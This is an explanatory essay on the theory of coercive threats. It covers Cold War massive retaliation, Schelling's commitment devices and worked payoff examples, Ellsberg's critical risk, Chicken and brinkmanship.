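# Commitment, credibility and the rationality of irrationality in the theory of coercive threats

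## Why a costly threat is hard to believe

A coercive threat is a declared intention to harm another party unless that party complies with a demand. Governments threaten war and sanctions, unions threaten strikes, and kidnappers threaten to kill hostages. Carrying out a threat usually harms the threatener too. A war kills soldiers on both sides, and strikers lose their wages. This creates the central problem in the theory of coercive threats. If the threatened party knows that the threatener would be worse off punishing a refusal than doing nothing, it has little reason to believe that the punishment will come.

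Economists and political scientists in the United States began studying the problem in the mid-1950s, mostly with nuclear war in mind. Some of their answers sound perverse. They argued that a party to a conflict can gain by giving up its freedom to choose, or by creating a danger it cannot fully control. They also argued that a party can benefit from being irrational, or from seeming so, a claim known as the rationality of irrationality.

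### Massive retaliation

The policy that set off the debate was largely an attempt to save money. In January 1954 the American secretary of state argued in a speech to the Council on Foreign Relations in New York, *The Evolution of Foreign Policy* (Dulles, 1954), that the Soviet leadership hoped to exhaust the United States and its allies by drawing them into one local defence after another. He said that meeting every attack where it came would require forces ready for the Arctic, the tropics, Asia, the Near East and Europe, and that no local defence could hold back the communist armies by itself. The Eisenhower administration had therefore decided to rely mainly on "a great capacity to retaliate, instantly, by means and at places of our choosing". Dulles did not name nuclear weapons, but his listeners understood that he meant them, and the policy became known as massive retaliation.

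Threats are appealing because one that works never has to be carried out, whereas an army in Korea costs money every year whether or not anyone attacks.

The administration was less clear about what it was threatening to do, and in response to what. Teaching American History's *Observations on Massive Retaliation*, a critique from March 1954, reports that Eisenhower denied the doctrine was new, Dulles insisted more modestly that it was, and the military chiefs explained most of it away. TIME's *STRATEGY* quotes Dulles telling reporters that he had never said the United States *would* retaliate instantly, and that the essential thing was to have the capacity.

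People doubted the intention to fight abroad, though few doubted the capacity. Schelling later wrote in *The Art of Commitment* that fighting abroad is a military act, but persuading others that one would do so, at great cost and risk, takes more than military strength. It also requires having or acquiring the intention and getting it across.

William Kaufmann, a political scientist at Princeton, made the best-known case against the policy in his November 1954 essay "The Requirements of Deterrence". According to an obituary by a former student, *William W. Kaufmann* (2009), his two main points were that the threat would stop being believable once the Soviet Union had enough nuclear weapons to fire back, and that the United States could defend many places without nuclear weapons, especially in the "grey areas" of the third world. Nobody would expect an American president to accept the destruction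 of American cities over a small, distant attack, so the threat would not prevent such attacks.

The strategist Bernard Brodie, who had taught Kaufmann at Yale, remembered the essay as a sharp rebuttal that won wide public attention, though his *A Review of William W. Kaufmann's The McNamara Strategy* (Brodie, 1965) is otherwise rather unenthusiastic about where Kaufmann's ideas had led. Army officers eagerly passed the essay around, but their enthusiasm is not much evidence that Kaufmann was right, because a policy built on bombers left the army with little to do.

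Better evidence comes from the war plan that the Eisenhower administration left behind. If the Soviet Union invaded any part of the free world, even without using a nuclear weapon, the Strategic Air Command would launch everything it had. According to William W. Kaufmann, who worked on the plan's replacement, that meant 3,423 bombs and warheads, which would kill 285 million Russians and Chinese. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor William Kaufmann* (1996), he called the plan so horrifying that a president would have found it extremely difficult to order. He also recalled European allies complaining more and more loudly that they could no longer count on the United States to use its weapons for them. These are the memories of a participant who had argued the point all along. Still, the allies' complaint matters, because the threat was meant to protect them and they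 had every reason to want it to work.

### Threats, warnings and promises

The economist Thomas Schelling separated several things that everyday speech calls "threats" in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and most later writers have followed him. In his strict sense, a threatener declares that it will respond to misbehavior by doing something it would plainly prefer *not* to do when the time came. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will shoot him is making a threat, at least if he would rather not face a murder trial. If the householder says instead that he will call the police, Schelling calls this a warning, because he would want to call them anyway and is only informing the trespasser.

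A warning can fail if the target does not believe the facts in it, but the speaker only has to convey something true about his own interests. To make a threat believable, he has to convince the target that he will act against those interests.

A promise is a pledge to do something the other party wants, usually in return for something. In the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) points out that a threat is costly when it fails, because the threatener must then carry out the punishment or back down, whereas a promise is costly when it succeeds, because the other party has done its part and expects what it was promised. In both cases, whoever made the commitment would rather not carry it out when the time comes.

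Credibility is the target's belief that the threatener will carry out the threat if the target refuses. A target can therefore believe a bluff or doubt a sincere threat.

Every threat also contains an assurance, a usually unspoken promise that the target will escape punishment if it complies. Schelling notes that a threat of massive destruction may deter an enemy only if the enemy also expects to be spared if it complies. An enemy that expects to be destroyed either way has no reason to hold back and may well strike first.

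### A threat worked out in numbers

A small example shows where a costly threat breaks down. The threatener demands a concession and says it will punish a refusal. The target then complies or refuses, and if it refuses, the threatener decides whether to punish it. The numbers are invented and measure how good or bad each outcome is for each party, with an unpunished refusal set at zero.

| Outcome | Threatener | Target |
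|---|---|---|
| The target complies | 5 | -3 |
| The target refuses and goes unpunished | 0 | 0 |
| The target refuses and the threatener punishes it | -2 | -10 |

The threatener strongly wants the concession. The target would prefer to keep what it has, but would much rather concede than be punished. In the case of massive retaliation, the target complies by leaving a neighbouring country alone, and the outcome assigned a value of zero is a small attack that goes unanswered.

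Such a game can be solved by working backwards from the last move. Suppose the target has already refused. The threatener can now punish, which gives it -2, or do nothing, which gives it 0, so it does nothing. Its earlier threat does not change this choice, because the threat was meant to prevent a refusal and the refusal has already happened. The target can work all this out before it chooses, so it expects 0 from refusing and -3 from complying, and it refuses. The threat achieves nothing, and a rational threatener would have known that before making it.

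Game theorists call this backward induction. They find the best choice at the last decision, treat it as settled, and then move to the decision before it.

There is another stable arrangement, in which the threatener plans to punish any refusal and the target plans to comply. Neither can gain by changing its plan alone. The target would drop from -3 to -10 if it refused, and the threatener already gets its 5 without having to punish. A pair of plans with this property is a Nash equilibrium, and for a long time game theorists had no formal reason to prefer the equilibrium in which the target refuses to the one in which it complies.

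In 1965 the German economist Reinhard Selten proposed that a plan must be rational at every later point where its owner might have to act, including points that will never come up if the plan works. This requirement is called subgame perfection, a "subgame" being whatever remains of the game from such a point onward. The plan to punish a refusal fails the test because, once the target has refused, the threatener would do better to drop it. The only equilibrium that meets the requirement is the one in which the target refuses and the threatener does not punish. Slantchev's notes apply the same method to stylised superpower crises. Some philosophers dispute that a rational agent must reconsider its plan in this way once the threat has failed.

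Now suppose that the punishment were certain, perhaps because a machine delivers it and the threatener has no say. The target then chooses between -3 for complying and -10 for refusing, so it complies. The threatener gets its 5, and nobody suffers the punishment. The threatener therefore does 5 points better if it *cannot* make the sensible choice after a refusal.

### What the target must believe about being spared

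The target complies in that last case only because it expects compliance to prevent the punishment. If it expected to be punished either way, and the two losses simply add up, it would get -13 by complying and -10 by refusing, so even a certain punishment would not make it comply. In this example the threatener doesn't need to do anything more to assure the target that compliance will prevent punishment, because it would lose 2 points and gain nothing by punishing a target that had complied.

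That is not always true. Schelling gives a game in which the assurance is as hard to believe as the threat. The target moves first and the threatener responds. Each cell lists the threatener's payoff and then the target's.

| | The threatener responds mildly | The threatener responds harshly |
|---|---|---|
| The target defies | 2, 5 | 1, 1 |
| The target cooperates | 4, 4 | 5, 0 |

Without any commitment, the threatener would respond mildly to defiance, which gives it 2 rather than 1, and harshly to cooperation, which gives it 5 rather than 4. The target foresees this and defies, which gives it 5 rather than 0. A believable threat to punish defiance is not enough on its own, because the target would still get 1 for defying and 0 for cooperating. A believable promise to treat cooperation mildly is not enough either, because the target would get 5 for defying and 4 for cooperating. If both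 are believable, the target gets 4 for cooperating and 1 for defying, so it cooperates, and the threatener gets 4 instead of 2.

### Whether the size of the cost matters

Schelling argued that a threat need not hurt the target more than the threatener to be plausible. The opposite view is a common intuition, and Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa took it in their 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions*. In the first example, if the threatener's payoff from punishing falls from -2 to -200, it still won't punish if it is free to choose. If it has no choice, the target still compares -3 with -10 and complies. Changing the payoff to -0.01 makes no difference either, because only the order in which each party ranks the outcomes matters. Schelling compares threatening to blow one's brains out over a companion's new suit, unless he hands over the last slice of toast, with threatening to throw one's scrambled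 eggs at him. In both cases, the companion's decision depends on whether he believes that the speaker has to do it.

Schelling allows one exception, a large one for nuclear weapons, because people make mistakes. If the target has probability *q* of refusing even a threat that is certain to be carried out, the threatener can expect 5(1 − *q*) − 2*q*, or 5 − 7*q*, which is more than 0 as long as *q* is below 5/7, about 71 per cent. If carrying out the threat would lose the threatener 200 instead of 2, the expected value is 5 − 205*q*, and the threat is worth making only if *q* is below about 2.4 per cent. So although the size of the disaster hardly affects whether a perfectly rational target gives way, it greatly affects whether anyone should make the threat.

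After 1961 Kaufmann and others in the Kennedy administration worked on plans that would spare Soviet cities at first, in the hope that the Soviet Union would spare American ones. Part of the purpose was to make the threat easier to believe. By the estimates Kaufmann recalled in 1996, the plans could cut American deaths from about a hundred million to about ten million. In terms of the example, this moved the threatener's payoff from punishing closer to zero but not above it, so backward induction gives the same answer as before. Kaufmann himself came to doubt that the change had made the threat much more credible, except as public relations.

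His proposal of 1954 went to the root of the problem. If the United States could defeat a small attack with ordinary forces, at a cost that it would willingly pay, then fighting back would be better for it than letting the attack pass. Give that response a payoff of 1 instead of -2 and the threat turns into a warning, which needs no special effort to be believable. (By the same reasoning massive retaliation may have been close to a warning while the Soviet Union could do little in reply, and Kaufmann's objection grew stronger as the Soviet arsenal grew.)

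This required the standing army that Dulles had wanted to avoid paying for. Schelling mentions that being ready to fight a limited war also weakens the threat of an unlimited one, because it gives the threatener a lesser evil to choose. Brodie similarly complained that the Kennedy administration's liking for options could make the penalties facing an aggressor less clear. He also believed that nuclear weapons had greatly reduced the chance of a war between the superpowers. If he was right, even a threat that a president would hate to carry out can deter. The example excludes this possibility because its target is sure of what the threatener will do, whereas no Soviet leader could be sure of what a president would do.

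### Three proposed remedies

Many threats cannot be turned into warnings, because the threatener has no response it would want to carry out. From 1956 on, strategists proposed three other ways to make such threats work, each of which interferes with a different step of the backward induction.

The threatener can bind itself in advance, either by removing its option to back down (worth 0) after a refusal or by making backing down more painful than punishing. Schelling set out this idea in "An Essay on Bargaining" (1956).

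A government can also leave the outcome partly to chance. No sane government would start a nuclear war in response to a small attack, but it might take a step that makes such a war somewhat more likely. The target then has to judge whether the probability of war exceeds its critical risk, the probability of punishment at which complying and refusing are equally bad.

The threatener can also be irrational, or persuade the target that it is. The argument for refusing depends on the threatener choosing 0 over -2, so a target that doubts it will do so can no longer count on going unpunished.

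## Binding oneself in advance, 1956 to 1960

Schelling's idea that a threatener should bind itself in advance came from negotiations over foreign aid rather than from nuclear strategy, according to Fontaine (2024) in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*. Schelling joined the Marshall Plan, the American programme for rebuilding Western Europe, in 1948, and later spent three years in Washington reviewing aid proposals for the White House. One example in his 1956 essay is about aid negotiations. If American officials are free to make the best deal they can, the other government expects them to give way rather than let the talks collapse. But if Congress has fixed their position by law and won't meet again in time to change it, they can't give way, and the other government knows it.

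Schelling extended the argument to military conflict after spending the summer of 1957 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force. Fontaine suspects that the argument fits enemies less well than allies, because allies normally expect to negotiate and an enemy may not want to.

### Making a claim true

When a single buyer faces a single seller, there is usually a range of prices both would accept, and economists had no good way to say where in that range the two would settle. Schelling looked for the answer in the tactics each side uses.

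Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. He can say he will go no higher, but the seller knows he would. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with someone else, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 worse off than walking away, whereas without the bet it would have left him $3,000 better off. The bet has made his claim true, so he is not deceiving the seller, who can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

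A threatener has a harder task than the buyer, who only has to fix his own position, because it has to fix its response. The commitment must take effect if the target refuses but leave the threatener free to spare a target that complies.

### Six devices

**Posting a forfeit.** The threatener can arrange to lose something if it backs down. In the example, punishing a refusal gives the threatener -2, and the table shows how large the loss has to be.

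| Forfeit | Payoff from backing down | Payoff from punishing | What the threatener does after a refusal | What the target does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | -2 | Backs down | Refuses |
| 1 | -1 | -2 | Backs down | Refuses |
| 3 | -3 | -2 | Punishes | Complies |

Any forfeit above 2 makes punishment the better choice, so the threatener never incurs it. A forfeit of 1 is worse than none, because the threatener still backs down and loses 1.

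The more the punishment would hurt the threatener, the larger the forfeit has to be. If punishing gives the threatener -200, he needs a forfeit above 200. Schelling gives a game in which one player needs a forfeit above 3 to make his threat believable and the other needs one above 4. If the only forfeit available lies between 3 and 4, only the first player can make a believable threat, and the second is at a disadvantage because he can't penalize himself severely enough. A president threatening nuclear war faces an extreme form of this problem, since it is hard to think of a forfeit worse for him than the destruction of American cities.

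A forfeit also fails as a commitment if it can be renegotiated. In the house example, the seller could offer the other party to the bet a small sum to cancel it, and that party has good reason to accept because he will collect nothing if the sale falls through. Schelling's remedy is for the buyer to bet with so many people that nobody could afford to track them all down.

An army that destroys the bridge behind it can't retreat when the enemy attacks. In the example, this removes the payoff of 0, and the threatener punishes a refusal because it has no other option. It would do so whether punishing gave it -2 or -200, so burning a bridge can support a threat that no forfeit would. But the army has to remove every way of giving in, because if it can still surrender, and would rather surrender than fight, the enemy has no more reason to hold back than before.

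**Handing the decision to an agent.** Suppose the threatener hires an agent to decide whether to punish a refusal, pays him 1 if he punishes and nothing if he doesn't, and bears all the other losses itself. Punishment would now give the threatener -3 instead of -2, but because the agent would punish a refusal, the target complies, and the threatener gets its 5 without paying the fee. In one of Schelling's own games, a player who decides for himself gets 1. If he hands the decision to an agent with different interests, he gets 5, and still has 3 after giving the agent 2.

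Schelling mentions motor insurers, who are readier than their customers to go to court because they have a reputation to protect in later cases. He also mentions the proposal in the late 1950s to give European governments nuclear weapons, which some people defended on the ground that those governments might be less hesitant to use them than the United States. The threatener must not be able to call the agent off, or it will do so as soon as the target refuses. It must also choose the agent with care. Schelling suggests that thugs and sadists make believable punishers, but a sadist might also punish a target that had complied, which would undo the assurance. (Fully automatic retaliation takes delegation to its limit by replacing the agent with a machine.)

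**Staking a reputation.** Backing down today can make a threatener's later threats less believable. Suppose the threatener would lose 2 by punishing now, and will soon make another demand worth 5 to it. If backing down would cut that demand's chance of success by 50 percentage points, the threatener would lose 2.5 on average by backing down, so it would do better to punish. The same is true for any cut of more than 40 percentage points.

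The later demand can even be on the same target, since a threatener can say it must stand firm now to be believed next time. Schelling notes that a union dealing with many employers can stake its reputation on a single wage claim, while an employer with one plant and one union can't. The device also requires publicity, because a concession damages a reputation only if others hear about it. Governments therefore sometimes make public statements that stir up opinion at home against any concession. Political scientists now call the resulting penalty for backing down "audience costs".

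A threatener can also divide one large threat into many small ones. Cutting off all aid to a country that misuses it would hurt both governments so much that the recipient may not believe the threat. A threat to make a small cut for each small misuse is easier to believe, and the recipient learns from the first few cuts to expect the rest.

Staking a reputation gives a government a reason to fight over things that are not worth fighting over. Fontaine quotes the political scientist Franklin Weinstein, who warned in 1969 that a nation could fulfil only so many irrational commitments before the policy itself stopped being rational. In May 1970, just after American troops invaded Cambodia, Schelling led a group of Harvard professors to the White House to tell Henry Kissinger, then the president's national security adviser, that they had lost confidence in the administration's foreign policy.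 In Fontaine's view, the invasion had turned the idea that American commitments depended on one another into a mere excuse for imperialism.

In the 1950s the United States kept troops in Europe partly as a tripwire, to convince the Soviet Union that the United States could not stay out of a European war. An attack would kill Americans, which would make it very hard for their government to do nothing. Schelling borrows the journalist Walter Lippmann's comparison of such troops to a jeweller's shop window, which anyone can break but not without causing an uproar.

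The tripwire makes the threat believable only if the deaths make doing nothing worse for the threatener than retaliating, for example because voters would not forgive a government that did not respond. Suppose the deaths lower the threatener's payoff by 1 whether or not it retaliates. Doing nothing then gives it -1 and retaliating gives it -3, so it does nothing. If leaving the deaths unanswered lowers its payoff by a further 3, doing nothing gives -4, and it retaliates.

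**Cutting communication.** A husband and wife are arguing by telephone about where to have dinner. She says where she is going and hangs up, so he has to go there if he wants to eat with her. In the running example, hanging up would not be enough, because a threatener that nobody can reach can still prefer 0 to -2. It has to set the punishment in motion first. It could send a messenger with orders to punish a refusal, then go where neither the messenger nor the target can find it. It then can't cancel the orders if it changes its mind, and the target can't plead with it.

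### When a commitment works

The target has to see the commitment. If the threatener secretly posts a forfeit of 3, the target still expects to go unpunished and refuses. The threatener then prefers to punish and ends up with -2, when it could have had 0 by making no threat. Words alone are seldom enough. Schelling points out that a man can say over the telephone that he has a loaded gun but can't show it.

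The target also has to understand exactly what will trigger the punishment. If the line is vague, both sides will want to agree afterwards that nobody crossed it. A threatener may therefore have to tie its threat to something easy to observe, such as carrying weapons, even if it only cares about their use.

The commitment must also be irreversible, because once the target has refused, both sides would gain by cancelling the threat and will look hard for a way to do so. Finally, the threatener must commit itself before the target acts or binds itself to refuse.

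Schelling imagined a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Bargaining there would be very short, because whoever said the words first would win. He found it remarkable that neither people nor nations have such a simple, universal way to bind themselves. Most of the ways they do have are ambiguous or only occasionally available.

He also conceded that an observer can seldom tell whether someone is using the tactic deliberately, by intuition or by accident. Union leaders who stir up their members before wage talks may be trying to make it harder for themselves to compromise, or may just be angry. His examples therefore make the logic plausible, but do not show how often the tactic succeeds.

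### What the target can do

A target can protect itself from a threat by making itself impossible to reach. A kidnapper can't collect a ransom if he can't find anyone to ask for it, so Schelling suggested a law confining the victim's friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurred, though he had little hope that it was practical. The target must disappear before the threatener commits itself, because otherwise it may be punished for not answering.

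It can also commit itself first to refusing. Suppose the target would forfeit 8 if it gave in. Complying then gives it -11, which is worse than the -10 it gets from being punished, so it refuses even a threat that is certain to be carried out. A threatener that sees this can expect only -2 from binding itself to punish, and does better to make no threat. In this example the target needs a forfeit above 7, while the threatener needs one above 2, so the threatener will usually find it easier to commit. A target can get the same protection from a refusal policy, a standing rule of not complying with threats of a given kind, if breaking the rule would cost it enough. (People now discuss such policies for AI agents too.)

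Another defence is to be unable to comply. A time lock on a bank vault protects the manager from robbers if they know about it. Voters in a secret ballot can't prove how they voted, so nobody gains by threatening them. Schelling stresses that the secrecy has to be *compulsory*. If voters could choose to show their ballots, a thug could order them to. In terms of the example, the threatener can't get its 5, and a threat can only leave it worse off.

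A target can sometimes make the punishment hurt less, perhaps by insuring itself. If punishment reduced its payoff by 2 instead of 10, it would rather be punished than give up something worth 3. It can also do the forbidden thing in small steps. A threatener with only one very large punishment may never find a step big enough to justify using it.

If both sides are already committed, the target can still help the threatener find a way out. It might argue that the threatener's words never covered this case, or offer a minor concession that the threatener can present as compliance. Schelling calls this casuistry, and it can rescue both sides. But if the target can see the loophole beforehand, it has less reason to believe the threat. The threatener therefore has to choose between a more credible threat and one that is easier to escape if it fails.

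### Chicken and the steering wheel

If the threatener binds itself to punish just as the target binds itself to refuse, the threatener gets -2 and the target gets -10, the worst outcome for both.

The usual illustration is Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. The philosopher Bertrand Russell compared the conduct of nuclear statesmen to this game. He warned, in a passage quoted in the encyclopedia article *Chicken (game)*, that they might play it safely a few times, but eventually neither side could bear the humiliation of swerving. The payoffs below are invented, and each cell lists the first driver's payoff and then the second's.

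| | The second driver swerves | The second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| The first driver swerves | 0, 0 | -1, 1 |
| The first driver goes straight | 1, -1 | -10, -10 |

Each driver wants to go straight if the other swerves, and to swerve if the other goes straight. Unless the drivers choose at random, the only stable outcomes are the two in which one driver goes straight and wins while the other swerves. The drivers cannot tell from the payoffs which of the two to expect.

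According to Brewminate (2025), the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn suggested in the 1960s that a driver in Chicken should wait until he has reached high speed and then throw his steering wheel out of the window. The other driver must then choose between -1 for swerving and -10 for crashing, so he swerves. Schelling describes the same manoeuvre with a car going too fast to stop, and borrows the legal term "last clear chance" for the other driver's final opportunity to prevent the accident. A driver in Chicken only has to bind himself to go straight whatever the other driver does, whereas a threat requires a conditional commitment.

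If both drivers throw away their steering wheels, they crash. Suppose each must decide without seeing what the other does, and both will swerve if both keep their wheels. Let *r* be the probability that the other driver throws his away. A driver who throws his wheel away has an expected payoff of (1 − *r*) − 10*r*, or 1 − 11*r*. A driver who keeps it has an expected payoff of −*r*, because he will have to swerve if the other has thrown his away. Throwing it away is better only if *r* is below 10 per cent. The choice of whether to throw away the wheel is itself a game of Chicken, and Kahn's trick helps a driver only if he is quicker than his opponent or his opponent would not think of it.

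Schelling found a real case in a newspaper report from May 1957. Striking Japanese railway workers had sat down on the tracks at more than 300 stations and stopped 48 passenger trains and 144 freight trains. As long as a driver can stop his train, he has to. Schelling suggested that the driver should set the train moving slowly, climb down where the strikers can see him and get back on further along the platform. The strikers would then have to move. They could defeat this tactic by chaining themselves to the rails and throwing away the key, but they would have to tell the driver before he left his cab.

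### Deadlock between uncertain commitments

Real commitments are rarely completely certain. A negotiator may announce a demand and learn only later whether he can drop it without losing too much. Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, modeled this situation formally. As Dutta (2010) describes the model in *On the Limits of Disagreement*, two bargainers choose at the same time whether to try to commit themselves, and how much each would lose by backing down is private information. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, reports that deadlock can occur in this model, and that every equilibrium carries some risk of it if a large loss from backing down is unlikely.

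The second result is surprising because weak commitments might seem safer. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how it can happen. Two parties are dividing 10 units. Each can try to commit itself to demanding 8, with a 20 per cent chance of being stuck with that demand. If neither is stuck, they get 5 each. If only one is stuck, it gets 8 and the other settles for 2. If both are stuck, they get nothing. The table gives the average payoffs.

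| | The second party tries to commit | The second party does not |
|---|---|---|
| The first party tries to commit | 4.8, 4.8 | 5.6, 4.4 |
| The first party does not | 4.4, 5.6 | 5, 5 |

Each party does better by trying to bind itself, whatever the other does. Both therefore try, and 4 per cent of the time both end up bound and the talks fail. They average 4.8 each, although they could have had 5 each if neither had tried.

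If the chance of getting stuck with a commitment were above 60 per cent, trying to commit would be too dangerous against an opponent who was also trying. The parties could then reach a stable arrangement in which only one of them tries and the talks never fail. So when commitments are weak, each party is willing to gamble that the other will be able to give way, and occasionally neither can and the talks fail.

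Both parties in this example learn who can no longer back down. In Crawford's model they don't learn this, so a party that could back down may hold out in the hope that the other will do so first. Talks can therefore fail even when one side could have given way.

Deadlock is unlikely when commitments are very weak. If each side's chance of getting stuck in the example falls from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, the chance of deadlock falls from 4 per cent to 0.01 per cent. Similarly, Tatur shows in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, which uses a more general model, that every equilibrium approaches the generalised Nash bargaining solution as both sides' power to commit approaches zero. This standard formula picks the division with the largest product of the two sides' gains, after weighting each gain for bargaining power.

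## Threats that raise a risk, from 1959

A target may give way without being certain that it will be punished. In the running example, it loses 3 by complying and 10 if the threatener punishes it, so even a moderate chance of punishment could be enough. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968) offered a way to calculate how large that chance must be. The text is a lecture from March 1959, when Ellsberg, an economist at RAND, gave a series in Boston on "The Art of Coercion". He treated blackmail and deterrence as one activity because both involve using threats to influence another's choice.

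### The critical risk

Ellsberg arranged the problem in a table with four outcomes. The target complies or resists, and the threatener accepts that choice or punishes the target. The table below uses the numbers from the running example, with the threatener's payoff first.

| | The threatener accepts | The threatener punishes |
|---|---|---|
| The target complies | 5, -3 | 3, -13 |
| The target resists | 0, 0 | -2, -10 |

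In both rows the threatener does 2 points better by accepting, so Ellsberg thought that threats are generally implausible from the start. But the target can't be sure what the threatener will do and has to act on an estimate. Let *p* be the probability of punishment if the target resists. Resisting then gives it −10*p* on average and complying gives it −3, so it complies if 10*p* is more than 3. The two are equally bad at *p* = 0.3. This threshold, called the critical risk, equals the loss from complying divided by the loss from punishment.

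The threatener can therefore lower the critical risk instead of raising the target's estimate. If it halves its demand, so that the target loses only 1.5 by complying, the critical risk falls to 0.15. Doubling the punishment has the same effect. A punishment of 1,000 would lower the critical risk to 0.3 per cent. This may be how massive retaliation could deter small attacks even if a president was very unlikely to order it. A Soviet leader who put the chance at 1 per cent would still have had good reason to hold back.

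The assurance matters here too, because the target cares how much resisting raises the chance of punishment. Suppose it sees a 50 per cent chance of punishment if it resists and 25 per cent if it complies. It expects −5 from resisting and −5.5 from complying, so it resists, although 50 per cent is well above the critical risk.

Ellsberg listed four ways to make a threat plausible enough. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably or post a forfeit, as in Schelling's 1956 essay. It can make the target unsure what would be rational. It can also appear irrational, or actually be so, as Ellsberg thought Hitler was. Ellsberg gave a separate lecture on the uses of madness.

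A threatener can make the target unsure whether punishment would be rational without committing itself or seeming mad. Suppose the target thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that the threatener would gain 1 by punishing a refusal, perhaps because the threatener's leaders care more about the disputed territory than they have revealed. Such a threatener would punish out of self-interest, and a 35 per cent chance of facing one is enough to make the target comply. A threatener that would actually lose 2 by punishing therefore benefits from the target's uncertainty. Ellsberg concluded that successful blackmail is an art rather than a matter of logic, because all these payoffs are estimates of what other people want.

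In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) used the same kind of ratio to analyze when a superpower would launch a surprise nuclear attack for fear of suffering one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that peace is worth 0 to the Soviet government, striking first −60 and being struck first −100. If it expects an American attack with probability *q*, waiting is worth −100*q*, so it prefers to strike once *q* is above 0.6. Suppose also that American bombers sit unprotected on their runways and a surprise attack could destroy most of them. The value of striking first might then rise to −10, and the critical risk would fall to 0.1. Ellsberg warned that at that level an attack could look reasonable in response to the kind of ambiguous signal that every warning system occasionally produces.

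He applied the ratio to a proposal to put unprotected missiles in Europe. The missiles would make an American first strike much more destructive but add little to retaliation, because the Soviet Union could destroy them before launch. If the Soviet Union's loss from being struck first rose to 150 and its loss from striking first stayed at about 60, its critical risk would drop from 0.6 to 0.4. The missiles would make a Soviet attack more likely. Missiles on submarines have the opposite effect, since they survive a surprise attack and make striking first almost as bad as being struck.

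### Punishment by lottery

A threatener need not threaten certain punishment if a 30 per cent chance of it is about enough. Schelling observes in *The Strategy of Conflict* that the reason to scale a threat down is that it may fail. Someone who has a grenade but would rather have tear gas can threaten a small chance of setting off the grenade.

Suppose the threatener commits itself to punishing a refusal with probability 0.35, say by drawing a ball from an urn. Refusing gives the target −3.5 on average and complying gives it −3, so it complies. If the target refuses anyway, by mistake or because the threatener has misjudged it, the threatener loses 0.7 on average instead of 2. This reduction matters most when punishment would also be a catastrophe for the threatener. In the table, *q* is again the probability that the target refuses regardless of the threat.

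| Cost to the threatener of punishing | Chance of punishment after a refusal | Threatener's expected payoff | Worth threatening if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 5 − 7*q* | 71% |
| 2 | 35% | 5 − 5.7*q* | 88% |
| 200 | 100% | 5 − 205*q* | 2.4% |
| 200 | 35% | 5 − 75*q* | 6.7% |

These figures assume that *q* stays the same whatever the size of the threat, which Schelling admits is rather special. The assumption fits if there are two kinds of burglar: those who steal for money and stop at the critical risk, and those who steal for fun and never stop. If burglars instead vary by degrees in how much risk deters them, a higher chance of prison deters more of them, so the best threat may be well above the minimum.

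The threatened punishment can also happen before the target has had time to comply. Schelling imagines a hitchhiker who pulls a gun on a driver. The driver accelerates as hard as he can and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The driver has to start carrying out the threat in order to make it, and for a few seconds they may crash whatever the hitchhiker decides. Suppose, in the running example, that the chance of such an accident is one twentieth of the threatened chance of punishment, and that punishment gives the threatener a payoff of −200. Even against a target that intends to comply, threatening certain punishment is then worth −5.25 to the threatener, while threatening a 35 per cent chance is worth about 1.4.

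A lottery doesn't make the threat easier to believe, though. If the target refuses and the draw calls for carrying out the threat, the threatener would rather ignore the result, so it still has to bind itself to accept it.

### Giving up control of the outcome

Schelling's next chapter, "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", describes threats in which the threatener does not fully control that last decision. A government that says it *may* retaliate admits that it can still decide, and the enemy can guess that it will decide not to. But if the government really does not fully control the outcome, the enemy gains much less by guessing what the government would prefer.

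Schelling's ideal device is a black box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel spins once a day, and if it stops at the wrong place, the box starts a total war without the threatener having to decide on it. The threatener shows the enemy that the box will keep running until the enemy complies and that nobody can stop it before then.

No government owns such a box, but Schelling thought that crises and small wars work in a similar way. When both sides put their forces on alert and each fears that the other may strike first, a false alarm or a panicking officer is more likely to start a war that neither government wants. Unlike drawing a ball from an urn, this process has no known odds, and nobody can set them exactly. To raise the risk, a government has to do something that leaves everyone less sure that the two sides can keep the war limited. It can't just announce that it was 2 per cent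 ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 per cent ready today.

Schelling defined brinkmanship as the deliberate creation of such a risk. He compared the brink to a curved slope that gets steeper towards the bottom. Two people roped together stand on it, and either may slip, despite his best efforts, and drag the other down. Schelling disliked the picture of the brink as the edge of a cliff, where a person can look down and calmly decide whether to jump.

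This changes the purpose of fighting a small war. Schelling pictured the American troops in Europe as a series of tripwires rather than a single one, each connected to its own chance of all-out war, with the chance growing as the enemy advanced. The troops could then deter an attack they had little hope of defeating. If the enemy attacked anyway, a government that had threatened a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war would probably avoid it, whereas a government that had threatened certain war would have to start one or back down. Schelling believed that the American landing in Lebanon in 1958 succeeded because it was risky, though he offered this as an opinion and gave no evidence from the Soviet side.

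A threat of this kind also keeps more of its credibility after a failure than a bluff does. Someone who calls a bluff learns that the threatener was not serious, but someone who provokes a crisis and gets away with it learns very little, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette is no reason to think the game is safe.

There is still a difficulty, because the threatener is also exposed to the risk. If the target has refused for good, a rational threatener would rather do nothing than accept a 35 per cent chance of losing 2. Schelling's examples avoid this because the target can still change its mind. If one person in a rowing boat threatens to tip it over unless the other rows, the other won't believe him, but if he starts rocking the boat, the danger lasts until the other picks up the oars. Each moment of rocking endangers him too but may get him what he wants, so a rational person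 could choose to keep rocking for a while.

### How much risk a state will run

How long someone making a threat should keep raising the risk depends on what he stands to gain and how stubborn he thinks his opponent is. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, describes a mathematical model of such a contest. Two nuclear-armed states compete for the same thing, and each decides only when to quit. The danger grows until the crisis ends, either because one side yields or because events run out of control.

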